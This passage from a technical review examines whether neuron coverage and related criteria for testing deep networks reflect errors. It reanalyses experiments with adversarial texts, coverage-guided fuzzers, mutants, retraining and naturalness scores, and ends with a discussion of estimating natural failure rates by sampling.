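1. Collect 5,000 test texts that the model classifies correctly, with equal numbers from each class.
2. Make small random changes to the letters or words of each text, and keep versions that the model still classifies the same way. These are the 5,000 noise texts.
3. Attack each original text with similar edits until the model's answer changes. These are the 5,000 adversarial texts.
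4. Add the noise texts to one copy of the original suite and the adversarial texts to another.
5. Compare the coverage of the two suites of 10,000.

In one example, the model correctly classified two questions as different in meaning. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not change the classification, so the result was a noise text. Changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the model classify the questions as equivalent, so that version was adversarial.

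The table shows how much each addition raised the score, on a scale where full coverage is usually 1. Decoder-only models, such as Llama-2, process text from left to right. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, process the whole text at once. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, combine the two designs. Causality-aware coverage treats the network as a graph and measures the share of its connections that statistical tests can recover from the activations the test suite produces.

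| Criterion | Decoder: noise | Decoder: adversarial | Encoder: noise | Encoder: adversarial | Both: noise | Both: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.216 | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.199 |
| Strong neuron activation | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.194 | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.209 |
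| Causality-aware coverage | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

Adding adversarial texts to the suite raises boundary coverage on the decoder-only models by 0.221, about half its starting value. Adding noise texts instead raises it by 0.216, so errors account for only 0.005 of the increase. Without the noise suite for comparison, boundary coverage would look very sensitive to errors.

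Neuron coverage on the decoder-only models is an exception. At a threshold of 0.75, adversarial texts raised it more than twice as much as noise texts did. The gap was much smaller on the other two kinds of model, so this result may not generalize.

Ren and colleagues add up the gains for all 33 combinations of criterion, setting and architecture and get 2.757 for noise and 2.849 for adversarial texts. Dividing the difference by 33 gives the average improvement the paper reports, 0.28 percentage points, but its abstract and main finding give 0.32%. The 33 pairs of gains it prints add up to only about 1.52 and 1.60, an average difference of 0.23 points. The conclusion is the same with either pair of totals, since the gain from noise is 95% to 97% as large as the gain from adversarial texts.

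The average is still a poor summary because the criteria have very different scales. On the decoder-only models, adversarial texts raised causality-aware coverage six times as much as noise did, but this difference barely affects the average because both gains are tiny.

### Significance, edits and fresh texts

To test whether the small differences were due to chance, Ren and colleagues ran paired t-tests on five subsamples for each combination. They excluded seven combinations in which coverage was saturated. Of the other 26, 16 had a p-value below 0.05, where chance would produce one or two. Most of the criteria therefore seem to respond to adversarial errors, but too slightly to be of much use to a tester. A low p-value here means that the difference recurs across subsamples of the same texts, which can happen even when the difference is very small.

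At least one p-value does not fit the other results. For boundary coverage on encoder-decoder models, noise raised the score more than adversarial texts did (0.208 against 0.199). A one-sided test for a larger adversarial gain should then give a p-value above 0.5, but the paper reports 0.064. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different runs.

Even the small remaining difference may be due to alteration rather than errors. An attack keeps editing a text until the model's answer changes, and it may concentrate on the words that most affect that answer. If the adversarial texts have more edits than the noise texts, or edits to more important words, part of the difference is due to alteration. Matching each adversarial text with a noise text that has the same number of edits to equally important words would solve this.

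Ren and colleagues conclude that coverage rises mainly because the suite gains new samples. Their experiment can't separate the effect of new samples from the effect of alteration, because they did not measure $C(S \cup F)$, the coverage of a third copy of the suite with 5,000 fresh, unaltered texts added.

The experiment also contains no natural errors. The researchers chose only original texts that the model classified correctly, so every error comes from an attack. They could easily test natural errors by adding 500 unaltered texts that the model misclassifies to one copy of the suite and 500 that it classifies correctly to another, with the same mix of topics and lengths.

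### Coverage and variety of content

The same criteria responded much more strongly to the variety of texts in a suite. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 correctly classified texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. On Llama-2, boundary coverage was 0.313, 0.327 and 0.450. Doubling the texts within one class added 0.014, while drawing half of the 5,000 from a second class added 0.123. The second increase is about 25 times the 0.005 that errors added on the decoder-only models. Coverage followed the expected order in 30 of 33 cases.

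They also compared the 5,000 original texts with 5,000 slightly altered copies of a small sample, and with a larger suite of such copies. They expected the originals to score highest and the 5,000 copies lowest. Coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarising. On BERT, boundary coverage was 0.496 for the originals and 0.323 for the 5,000 copies.

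These results suggest that testers can use coverage to distinguish a varied suite from a repetitive one even when neither contains an error. That might help them find natural errors if varied suites also reveal more faults, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues found for geometric diversity. But the comparisons are extreme, since few testers would need a coverage score to notice that a suite consists of near-copies or covers only one class.

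### Neural coverage

The comparison of originals with noisy copies comes from Yuan and colleagues, who introduced neural coverage in 2023. Despite its name, it works quite differently from neuron coverage. It has no thresholds or sections, and it measures how widely the activations in each layer spread and how strongly they vary together. For two neurons with outputs $o_i$ and $o_j$, the covariance over the test suite is

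$$\varsigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(o_i - \mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j - \mathbb{E}[o_j])\big]$$

which for $i = j$ is the variance of a single neuron. If layer $l$ has $m_l$ neurons, the score of the network is

$$\text{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\varsigma_{ij}|$$

The score is an average over the suite, so it does not rise automatically as the suite grows. Averaging removes one cause of the size problem but creates others, which Kim and colleagues describe in their 2026 critique. If two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite still contains both original tests.

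Yuan and colleagues remedied this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the inputs. If +10 and −10 come first, the tester ignores the other two and the score stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, all four inputs count and the score ends at 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the lowest score was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. That variation is larger than many differences between suites in Ren and colleagues' experiments, where none of the tests on neural coverage was significant.

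### Altered inputs that cause no errors

Yuan and colleagues also noticed that criteria might respond to alteration instead of errors. To check, they made adversarial changes to 1,000 of the 10,000 test images without changing the network's answers. They reasoned that this suite should score lower than the full test set, because it was a tenth of the size and revealed no errors. They also expected suites of successful adversarial examples to score higher than the test set.

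Many existing criteria satisfied the second expectation, but only neural coverage also satisfied the first. The other criteria scored a set of 1,000 altered images at least as high as a set of 10,000 ordinary ones, even though the alterations had not changed how the network handled the images. This is strong evidence that these criteria respond to alteration, and it agrees with what Ren and colleagues later found for text.

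This comparison is weaker evidence that neural coverage responds to faults. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the score in every network they examined. That layer is the closest to the answer, so changing the answer tends to change its activations a lot. An attack such as projected gradient descent is also designed to make the network as wrong as possible, which may push the activations to extremes. Neural coverage could therefore separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones because it mostly measures the spread of activations near the output. On natural errors, where the network is often unsure, the score might not rise at all.

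Kim and colleagues reject the expected ordering because coverage and fault detection are different. They also object to treating the altered images as weak tests. Adversarial changes that don't cause an error still move an image towards the boundary between two classes, where a later version of the network might go wrong.

They also question the ordering by diversity. Using histograms of activations on CIFAR-10, they found that noisy copies of 100 random images closely resembled the full test set, while copies of 100 similar images did not. But a suite can match the test set's average activations without containing as many different pictures, so this is weak evidence that the noisy copies are as varied as 10,000 photographs. It does show that researchers need to say which kind of diversity they mean before ranking suites by it.

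### Planted faults in networks

Kim and colleagues tested the supposedly weak suite with mutants, which are models with planted faults that imitate developers' mistakes, such as a badly chosen training setting. They produced 101 mutants for CIFAR-10 and altered the test images without changing the original network's answers. The ordinary test set killed 44 mutants and the altered one killed 46.

A difference of two kills is not statistically significant, however much the two sets of kills overlap, so it does not show that the altered suite is better. Suppose the altered suite killed $b$ mutants that the ordinary suite missed, and the ordinary suite killed $c$ that the altered one missed, so that $b - c = 2$. If the suites were equally good, each of these $b + c$ mutants would be equally likely to have been killed by either suite. The strongest case for a real difference is $b = 2$ and $c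 = 0$, and even then chance would produce a gap at least this large half the time. With $b = 12$ and $c = 10$, it would do so 83% of the time.

The mutant experiment is still a problem for Yuan and colleagues' claim that altered images without errors make a weak suite. The altered suite killed about as many mutants as the ordinary test set, so it is not weak in any obvious sense. But Kim and colleagues describe altering the original test set, while Yuan and colleagues altered only 1,000 of its images. If the suite in the mutant experiment was full-sized, the result doesn't show whether the smaller suite would have done as well.

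The 46 kills may also have another cause. The changes bring images close to the decision boundary of one network. Any retrained network has a slightly different boundary, so it might classify these images differently even without a planted fault. Testing the altered images on several fault-free networks, retrained in the same way as the mutants, would show how often this happens.

Researchers evaluating test criteria can plant faults before choosing any inputs, so the faults can't be a product of the search. It is less certain whether planted faults predict the discovery of real ones. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues describe two studies of ordinary programs that reached different conclusions. One, with 357 real faults, found a moderate to strong correlation between killing mutants and detecting real faults. The other, with 231 real faults, found a negligible to weak correlation among suites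 of the same size. Kim and colleagues recommend using real faults where possible, but a comprehensive collection of them does not yet exist for neural networks. A planted fault in the training code is also a different target from a natural misclassification, since a soundly built network still makes mistakes.

### Nested suites

Instead of assuming that one suite is stronger than another, Kim and colleagues recommend building suites that contain each other:

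$$T_1 \subset T_2 \subset T_3 \subset \dots$$

In ordinary software, $T_2$ can't reveal fewer faults than $T_1$, because it includes every test in $T_1$. Researchers can then measure how much a criterion's score changes at each step. This works only for criteria whose scores never fall when a suite grows, which excludes neural coverage in its basic form.

Nesting alone brings the size problem back, because each suite is larger than the one before it. The solution is to build several nested sequences from the same starting suite and add the same number of inputs to each at every step. One sequence could add random natural inputs, and another could add natural inputs that raise coverage. If the second kills more mutants or reveals more natural faults at the same size, the difference can't be due to the number of inputs, to alteration or to a search for errors.

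## Comparing generators with and without coverage guidance

Using a criterion as the target of a generator calls for a different experiment from scoring finished suites. The experimenter runs one generator with its coverage term switched on and again with it switched off, keeping the seed inputs, the permitted alterations, the computing budget and the search for errors the same. Suppose the generator alters an input $x$ into $x'$ to maximise

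$$J(x') = E(x') + \lambda\, C(x')$$

where $E$ rewards wrong answers, $C$ rewards coverage, and $\lambda$ is the weight on coverage. If $F(\lambda)$ is the number of distinct, valid failures found within the budget, the benefit of guidance is $F(\lambda) - F(0)$. If Li and colleagues are right about the earlier studies, $F(0)$ should be about as large as $F(\lambda)$.

### A coverage term added to two attacks

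Harel-Canada and colleagues came closest to this design. They took Carlini and Wagner's attack and projected gradient descent (PGD) and gave each an extra term that tends to raise neuron coverage. With the extra term, Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises

$$c \cdot L\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) + \|\delta\|_\infty + \lambda \sum_l \text{div}\big(\text{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U\big)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary attack on the network $h$, with $y$ as the right label and $\delta$ as the change. The last term penalises each layer $l$ for uneven activations by comparing them with a uniform distribution $U$. If $a_i$ is neuron $i$'s share of the total activation in a layer of $m$ neurons, the penalty is

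$$\text{div} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \log(m\, a_i)$$

For a layer of four neurons, the penalty is 1.22 when their shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.11 when they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the activations are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one neuron exceeds a threshold of 0.2 in the first case and three do in the second, so reducing the penalty has raised coverage.

The experiment used four classifiers for digits, two for CIFAR-10 and two networks that predict steering angles. Each suite started as 100 images with equal numbers from every class. The researchers varied the weight $\lambda$, the layer it applied to and the attack's settings, which gave 2,095 suites. They counted every successful attack as a detected defect.

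| Weight on coverage, $\lambda$ | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

These averages are the most direct evidence on coverage guidance, and they count against it. Even the smallest weight on coverage lowered the attacks' average by 12 percentage points. Pei and colleagues had also seen a drop when they switched on DeepXplore's coverage term.

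However, adding any second goal to an attack can make it less effective at the first. For example, a term that rewarded bluer images might also lower the success rate, but that would not show that blue images contain few errors. The observed drop shows that this way of pursuing coverage does not help the attacks, but not whether the newly covered states contain fewer errors than the old ones. A third version of the generator, with an irrelevant term of similar strength, would help separate these explanations.

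The extra term also did not consistently raise coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, it raised the networks' coverage by an average of 17% of its starting value, but at 0.75 it lowered one steering network's coverage by 16%.

### Correlations across the 2,095 suites

Harel-Canada and colleagues based their main conclusion on correlations between coverage and attack success. They calculated 64 correlations, one for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Of these, 2 were strongly positive, which they defined as at least 0.7, and 33 were negative. The table gives the results for a threshold of 0.2.

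| Network | Carlini and Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FCNet5, digits | −0.23 | −0.52 |
| FCNet10, digits | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| Conv1DNet, digits | – | −0.37 |
| Conv2DNet, digits | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| DAVE2, steering | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| DAVE2-N, steering | – | −0.10 |

Both strong positive correlations came from FCNet10 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. Under PGD, the same network's correlations at those thresholds were slightly negative.

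These correlations suggest that neuron coverage was an unreliable guide to attack success, but they are not enough to support the paper's conclusion that raising coverage is likely to harm defect detection. Eight of the 64 results have no correlation value, and of the other 56, 33 are negative and 23 are positive. Even if all 56 were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. For seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, the average correlation is between −0.08 and 0.10.

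ResNet56 is a possible exception, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 under both attacks at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. But the suites also differed in how far the attack could change an image. A looser limit could raise both success and coverage, producing a positive correlation even if coverage contributed nothing. The comparison of weights is better evidence because it isolates the coverage term, provided the other settings were balanced across the weights.

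### Reaching the target the easy way

A generator will meet its target in the easiest way available. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture containing both activates both neurons, so the generator meets the coverage target without testing either object alone.

The researchers found something similar with digits. Some classes activate more neurons than others even in unaltered images, and over a range of thresholds the digit 8 ranked highest on average and 6 lowest. The researchers altered 300 correctly classified images, 30 of each digit, to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, and the network then classified 45% of the images as 8, because pushing images towards 8 was an easy way to activate more neurons.

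They measured this kind of skew with an evenness score. If $p_k$ is the share of predictions that go to class $k$, and there are $|C|$ classes, the score is

$$-\frac{\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log |C|}$$

which is 1 when all classes are equally common and 0 when every prediction is the same. The paper gives a score of 0.26 for the altered digits, but that figure must be wrong if 45% of the predictions were 8. Even if all the others belonged to one other class, the score would be 0.30.

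The skew was also less common than the paper's wording suggests. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the evenness of predictions, 21 were negative and 39 were positive, but only 3 of the positive ones were strong. The digit experiment shows that a generator can raise coverage by favouring one class, but in most configurations higher coverage was associated with slightly more even predictions.

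The same shortcut exists in ordinary programs. Suppose a program takes a special branch for numbers above 100, and that branch fails only for numbers above 10,000. A generator that aims for branch coverage can stop at 101 and record the branch as covered. A random number between 0 and a million would expose the fault 99% of the time.

### A coverage condition in person detection

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested YOLOv3, an object detector, on photographs of crowds with and without a coverage requirement. They altered the photographs either through ordinary changes, such as to brightness, sharpness and scale, or through an attack. An altered photograph counted as a failure if the detector's precision score fell to at most 60% of its score on the original, or 30% in a stricter version. In the guided runs, the altered photograph also had to have higher coverage than the original.

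The researchers then retrained the detector with the failures they had found. The table shows the average improvement as a percentage of the original detector's score.

| Alterations used to find failures | Test photographs | With coverage condition | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes | Unaltered | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| | Corrupted | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| | Attacked | 60.3 | 63.5 |
| Attack | Unaltered | 26.4 | 27.2 |
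| | Corrupted | 35.9 | 36.4 |
| | Attacked | 63.5 | 67.2 |

The coverage condition brought no visible benefit. The differences in favour of leaving it out are too small to count against coverage, because each unguided average comes from only two retrained detectors and each guided average from eight. The two unguided detectors trained on ordinary changes improved by 58.3% and 68.6% on attacked photographs, so a gap of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance.

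The guided detectors may also have had fewer new photographs to learn from, because the coverage condition can only reject failures that the unguided version would accept. Retraining on equal numbers of photographs would have been a fairer test.

This experiment is still unusually useful because it also tests the detector on unaltered photographs. The gain on those was about 26% with or without coverage guidance. Some of it probably came from additional data, because the pipeline added the original photographs to the training set along with the altered ones, and the first detector had not trained on the originals.

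### A gain from guidance on mutated texts

Ren and colleagues found an apparent benefit from using coverage to guide a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly makes small changes to inputs in search of failures. They changed 1,000 starting texts by replacing words with synonyms, altering tenses or repeating words. When a changed text raised coverage without causing an error, the fuzzer queued it for further changes. For comparison, they applied the same kinds of change at random, without coverage guidance. Each method generated 10,000 texts for the classification tasks.

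| Guidance | Adversarial texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | 15.89% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 16.04% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 18.15% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 18.01% |
| All three criteria | 2,045 | 20.45% |

Combining the three criteria raised the share of adversarial texts by 4.56 percentage points, a 29% increase in their number. The abstract reports this as an increase of "4.56%", and the introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of the counts. The gain of 15 texts from neuron coverage alone is well within chance variation. The gain of 456 from the combination is too large to attribute to chance, although texts that descend from the same seed are not independent.

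The fuzzer's queue could explain its advantage over the random method, for reasons that have little to do with coverage. Texts returned to the queue could accumulate edits over several rounds, while the random method is described as changing the original texts. A text with five edits is more likely to get a different answer than a text with one. Combining three criteria also gives a text more ways to qualify for another round, so the number of edits could explain why the combination did best.

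A fair control would return the same number of texts to the queue but choose them at random. If that version also found about 2,045 adversarial texts, repeated editing would explain the gain, whereas if it found about 1,600, coverage would explain it. The experiment could also compare texts with equal numbers of edits.

The comparison also fixed the number of texts but not the computing time. At its success rate of 15.89%, random mutation would need about 12,870 texts to find 2,045 adversarial ones, which is 2,870 more than it processed. Combined guidance took about 265 seconds. If that is the extra time compared with random mutation, the random method would have to process about 11 additional texts a second to find as many adversarial texts in the same total time.

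Guidance also made a difference in translation and summarising, as measured by the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely a model's output matches a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% with random mutation and by 10.65% with guidance from all three criteria. The same accumulation of edits could be responsible, and a heavily edited source text may need a different translation anyway.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing against gradient attacks

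Other studies have compared generators that differ in more than their use of coverage. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared PGD with DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer that rotates, shifts, blurs or otherwise transforms images. Each method produced 1,000 images for each of eight networks.

On seven of the networks, at least 99.8% of the PGD images caused errors, compared with 62% to 94% of the DeepHunter images. The exception was VGG-16, a CIFAR-10 classifier, where 94.4% of the DeepHunter images caused errors, compared with 88.7% of the PGD images. DeepHunter's images also differed more from their originals. For the digit networks, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.96 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, while for PGD images it stayed at 0.3.

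These results don't isolate the effect of coverage. PGD follows the gradient of the loss directly towards an error, while DeepHunter applies transformations from a fixed list, so PGD would probably find errors more efficiently even if DeepHunter ignored coverage. A researcher would have to run DeepHunter with its coverage feedback switched off to find out what coverage contributes.

In a smaller but more informative experiment in the same paper, Yan and colleagues modified gradient attacks to limit the change in coverage while searching for errors. The attacks still succeeded almost every time on every network. A generator therefore doesn't have to reach new coverage to find adversarial examples, which fits Li and colleagues' argument.

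### Retraining as a measure of a suite's value

If a developer wants failures mainly for retraining, a suite's value depends on how much retraining on it improves the network. Yan and colleagues retrained their networks on coverage-guided images or on PGD images and measured accuracy on three kinds of test. The numbers in brackets are changes in percentage points from the original network.

| Network | Retrained on | Ordinary images | DeepHunter images | PGD images |
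|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, digits | Coverage-guided | 98.7% (+0.1) | 90.3% (+2.4) | 0% (0) |
| | PGD | 97.6% (−1.1) | 91.3% (+3.4) | 19.2% (+19.2) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Coverage-guided | 75.4% (−16.4) | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.1% (+0.1) |
| | PGD | 86.7% (−5.0) | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% (+36.6) |
| SADL-1, house numbers | Coverage-guided | 94.0% (+4.3) | 83.0% (+6.9) | 0% (0) |
| | PGD | 85.8% (−3.9) | 71.3% (−4.8) | 46.6% (+46.6) |

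Networks mostly improved on the kind of alteration they had trained on. Yan and colleagues conclude that PGD training cannot improve accuracy on coverage-guided images, but on LeNet-1 it improved that accuracy more than coverage-guided training did.

For natural errors, the most interesting result is that coverage-guided retraining raised accuracy on ordinary images for all three house-number networks, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, while PGD training lowered it. The gain might come from coverage or just from more varied training images. Developers routinely add rotated and blurred images because the variety helps. Retraining on the same number of transformed images, chosen without regard to coverage, would show whether the criterion helped. The benefit was also inconsistent. ResNet-20 lost 16 points, and VGG-16 fell to 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes, after its training failed to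 converge.

In another experiment, Yan and colleagues added images to the training data in ten batches of 250, choosing those that raised coverage most. Coverage grew with each batch, but robustness to attacks went up and down. They took this as evidence against a monotonic relationship between the two. But steady improvement is a demanding standard, because a network's robustness can vary between training runs for other reasons. The experiment also had no comparison series of random batches of the same size, which could have shown whether choosing by coverage was any better.

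Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied 100 models. They trained 25 on digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, attacked each with three methods, and produced the other 75 by retraining each model separately on each set of adversarial examples. They measured robustness with the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input, and the CLEVER score, which estimates a distance within which an image has no adversarial examples.

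Few coverage criteria correlated significantly with either measure. The significant correlations between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score were weak and negative, from −0.16 to −0.29. After retraining, improvements in coverage did not correlate with improvements in robustness either, except for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10, where the correlation was negative.

Dong and colleagues computed coverage with the same standard test set for every model of a given dataset, so the differences in coverage came from the models, not the test suites. The retraining images came from ordinary attacks that used no coverage guidance, so the study did not compare generation with and without it. The results undermine the use of coverage as a certificate of robustness, but they provide little evidence about whether coverage can improve a generator.

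### Searching for robustness openly

A test generator can target robustness to attacks directly. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) generates test inputs, retrains the network on them and repeats until the network is robust enough. It has no coverage term and instead rates an input by how close it comes to the highest loss in the neighbourhood of its seed, because an input near such a peak should be a strong adversarial example and therefore useful for training.

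If $x_0$ is the seed, $x^t$ the generated input and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x^t$, the rating is the most that the loss could still rise within distance $\varepsilon$ of the seed, judging by the gradient:

$$c(x^t) = \max_{\|x - x_0\| \leq \varepsilon} \langle x - x^t,\, g \rangle$$

A value of zero means that no permitted step is expected to raise the loss. For Euclidean distance, Wang and colleagues simplify this to $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$, but the full solution is $\varepsilon \|g\|_2 - \langle x^t - x_0, g \rangle$. The simplified version can be large at the edge of the neighbourhood even when the loss can't rise further within it. In practice, RobOT's rating is therefore closer to a measure of how steep the loss is. RobOT searches for some inputs with high ratings and others with low ratings, while also pushing the network away from its current answer.

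Wang and colleagues ran RobOT and ADAPT, a coverage-guided fuzzer, for the same amount of time on four datasets. They then retrained a network on each set of failures and measured its accuracy on images from FGSM and PGD attacks. The table shows the results after 20 minutes.

| Dataset | Failures found: RobOT | ADAPT | Accuracy under attack: RobOT | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.0% | 54.4% |
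| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.0% | 27.2% |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 33,692 | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.4% | 20.5% |

ADAPT found more failures than RobOT on every dataset, but retraining on RobOT's failures produced a more robust network. Accuracy under attack, averaged over runs of 5, 10 and 20 minutes, was 39.67% with RobOT and 24.79% with ADAPT. Wang and colleagues explain that ADAPT generates many inputs around the same seed, and not all of them are useful for retraining. The number of failures was therefore a poor measure of a suite's value here, even for security testing.

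The outcome measure favours RobOT because FGSM and PGD, like RobOT, follow the loss gradient. In a separate test, retraining networks on images from those attacks made them robust to those attacks but not to altered images in general. The retrained networks were much less accurate on images from coverage-guided generators, averaging 14% to 19% on CIFAR-10.

Adversary-oriented search does not confound RobOT's results, because Wang and colleagues set out to improve robustness to attack and do not attribute the errors it finds to another quantity. Their results give no reason to expect that retraining on attack images reduces natural errors, since accuracy on the ordinary test images fell slightly afterwards on all four datasets, by up to 1.7 points on SVHN.

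### When a generated failure is valid

A generated failure is relevant to natural errors only if the altered input could plausibly occur and the original label is still right. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepXplore and DeepTest, another coverage-guided generator, had turned many driving scenes into completely white images but kept the original steering angles as labels. Nobody could work out the right angle from a white image, so a wrong prediction on one doesn't show how well the network drives.

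Coverage guidance can worsen the problem of invalid inputs. Boundary coverage increases when activations fall outside the training range, and a nonsensical image can cause this as easily as an unusual but real scene. In a hypothetical example, a guided generator reports 1,000 failures, of which 40% are valid, and an unguided one reports 600, of which 90% are valid. The unguided generator has found more valid failures (540 against 400), but a comparison of raw counts would favor the guided one.

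Many generators limit pixel changes to keep images valid, but the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters what the image means. Tilting a photograph slightly can change some pixels completely while leaving the scene recognisable. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes pixel distance a less than ideal measure, yet they treat smaller and less visible changes as a sign of better test images.

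Less visible changes are more likely to leave the original label correct, but they don't make the input natural. A camera is very unlikely to produce the faint pattern that PGD calculates, while fog is common even though it is highly visible. A foggy road may therefore be a better test for natural errors than an attacked image that looks identical to the original.

Small changes can also accumulate even if each one passes a similarity check. Pavlitskaya and colleagues reject an altered photograph if it differs too much from its source. In the second stage of their procedure, however, they alter the saved failures again and compare each result with the first altered version instead of the original photograph. The procedure also stretches and crops the image after the check.

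For text, Ren and colleagues avoided swapping words because it can reverse the meaning, as when "I saw a man with a telescope" becomes "I saw a telescope with a man". Replacing words with synonyms is safer, but several replacements in a row can also shift the meaning. The guided method in their fuzzing experiment could edit a text repeatedly, so the right answer may have changed for some of the additional "adversarial" texts it found.

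### What automatic naturalness scores miss

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so Harel-Canada and colleagues used two automatic scores, both based on a network trained on ImageNet. The inception score is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the scoring network's spread of answers for one image, $p(y)$ is the average spread over the suite, and KL measures how much the two differ. The score is high when the network recognises each image confidently and the images belong to many different classes.

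The Fréchet inception distance compares the altered images with the originals. It summarises the features of each set by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then computes

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower distance means the two sets are more alike. In one pair of suites, the first had neuron coverage of 0.29 and a distance of 0.10, while the second had coverage of 0.33 and a distance of 2.96. The images in the second suite were also visibly more distorted.

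Without the digit networks, the researchers had four models, two attacks, four thresholds and two scores, which again gave 64 results. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with naturalness in 1 of them and a negative correlation in 44. They report that FID got worse with higher coverage in every configuration. If so, 32 of the 44 negative results came from FID and only 12 from the inception score, which must then have improved with coverage in the other 20 configurations. The apparent effect of coverage therefore differs between the two scores. More than half of the PGD results were also not statistically significant.

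The disagreement is understandable because FID measures distance from the original images. Any term that makes an attack change the images more tends to raise FID, whether the result looks like noise or like a different but realistic scene. A set of sunny streets redrawn in heavy rain could get a poor FID even if every picture were realistic.

Neither score measures whether an image's label is correct. If a generator turns a 3 into a perfectly drawn 8 and keeps the label "3", the image looks natural, but the reported error comes from the generator's wrong label. Both scores also describe a whole suite, so many good images can hide a few absurd ones. And because the scores come from a neural network, a pattern that misleads the network under test may also mislead the scoring network.

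Human judges can check what these scores miss. They should see the images in random order, mixed with unaltered ones, without knowing the intended labels or which generator made them. Each judge would say what each image shows and whether it could have come from ordinary use. Only images that most judges find plausible and label as intended should count as tests. People misread some real digits too, so the judges' accuracy on the unaltered images sets a realistic upper limit for the generated ones.

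A generative model learns from real data to produce similar new examples, which can reduce the number of absurd images. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe DeepRoad, which uses such a model to redraw road scenes in rain or snow. It exposed new faults without targeting neuron coverage. But a model that draws realistic digits can also draw a shape halfway between a 3 and an 8, for which neither label is clearly right. And if a program searches the model's output for images that a classifier gets wrong, the number it finds still depends on how hard it searches.

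Even a realistic image with the right label may show a situation that hardly ever arises. A generator could produce a thousand valid failures on hail-covered roads at sunset, which a car might drive on once in its lifetime, and only ten on wet roads at dusk, which the car drives on every week. Those ten could matter far more to the driver, but counting valid failures weights them all equally.

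## Estimating the natural failure rate when tests were chosen to fail

In operational testing, the tester gathers unlabelled inputs from actual use, labels a sample of them and estimates the natural failure rate, which takes into account how often each kind of input comes up. Li and colleagues contrast this with debug testing, which looks for as many errors as possible regardless of how often users would trigger them. They describe a hospital considering another provider's model for telling malignant from benign MRI scans. The hospital can easily collect scans of its own patients, but confirming a diagnosis may take a biopsy, so it needs a precise estimate from few labels.

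### Simple random sampling

Suppose a tester has $N$ unlabelled operational inputs and can afford to label $n$ of them. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the model gets input $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. If every input has the same chance of selection, the share of errors in the sample estimates the natural failure rate $p$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \qquad\qquad \text{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

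The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the gap between the estimate and the true rate. Halving it takes four times as many labels. The size of the pool hardly matters. If the tester never picks the same input twice, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$, which is 0.99 for $n = 200$ inputs out of $N = 10{,}000$.

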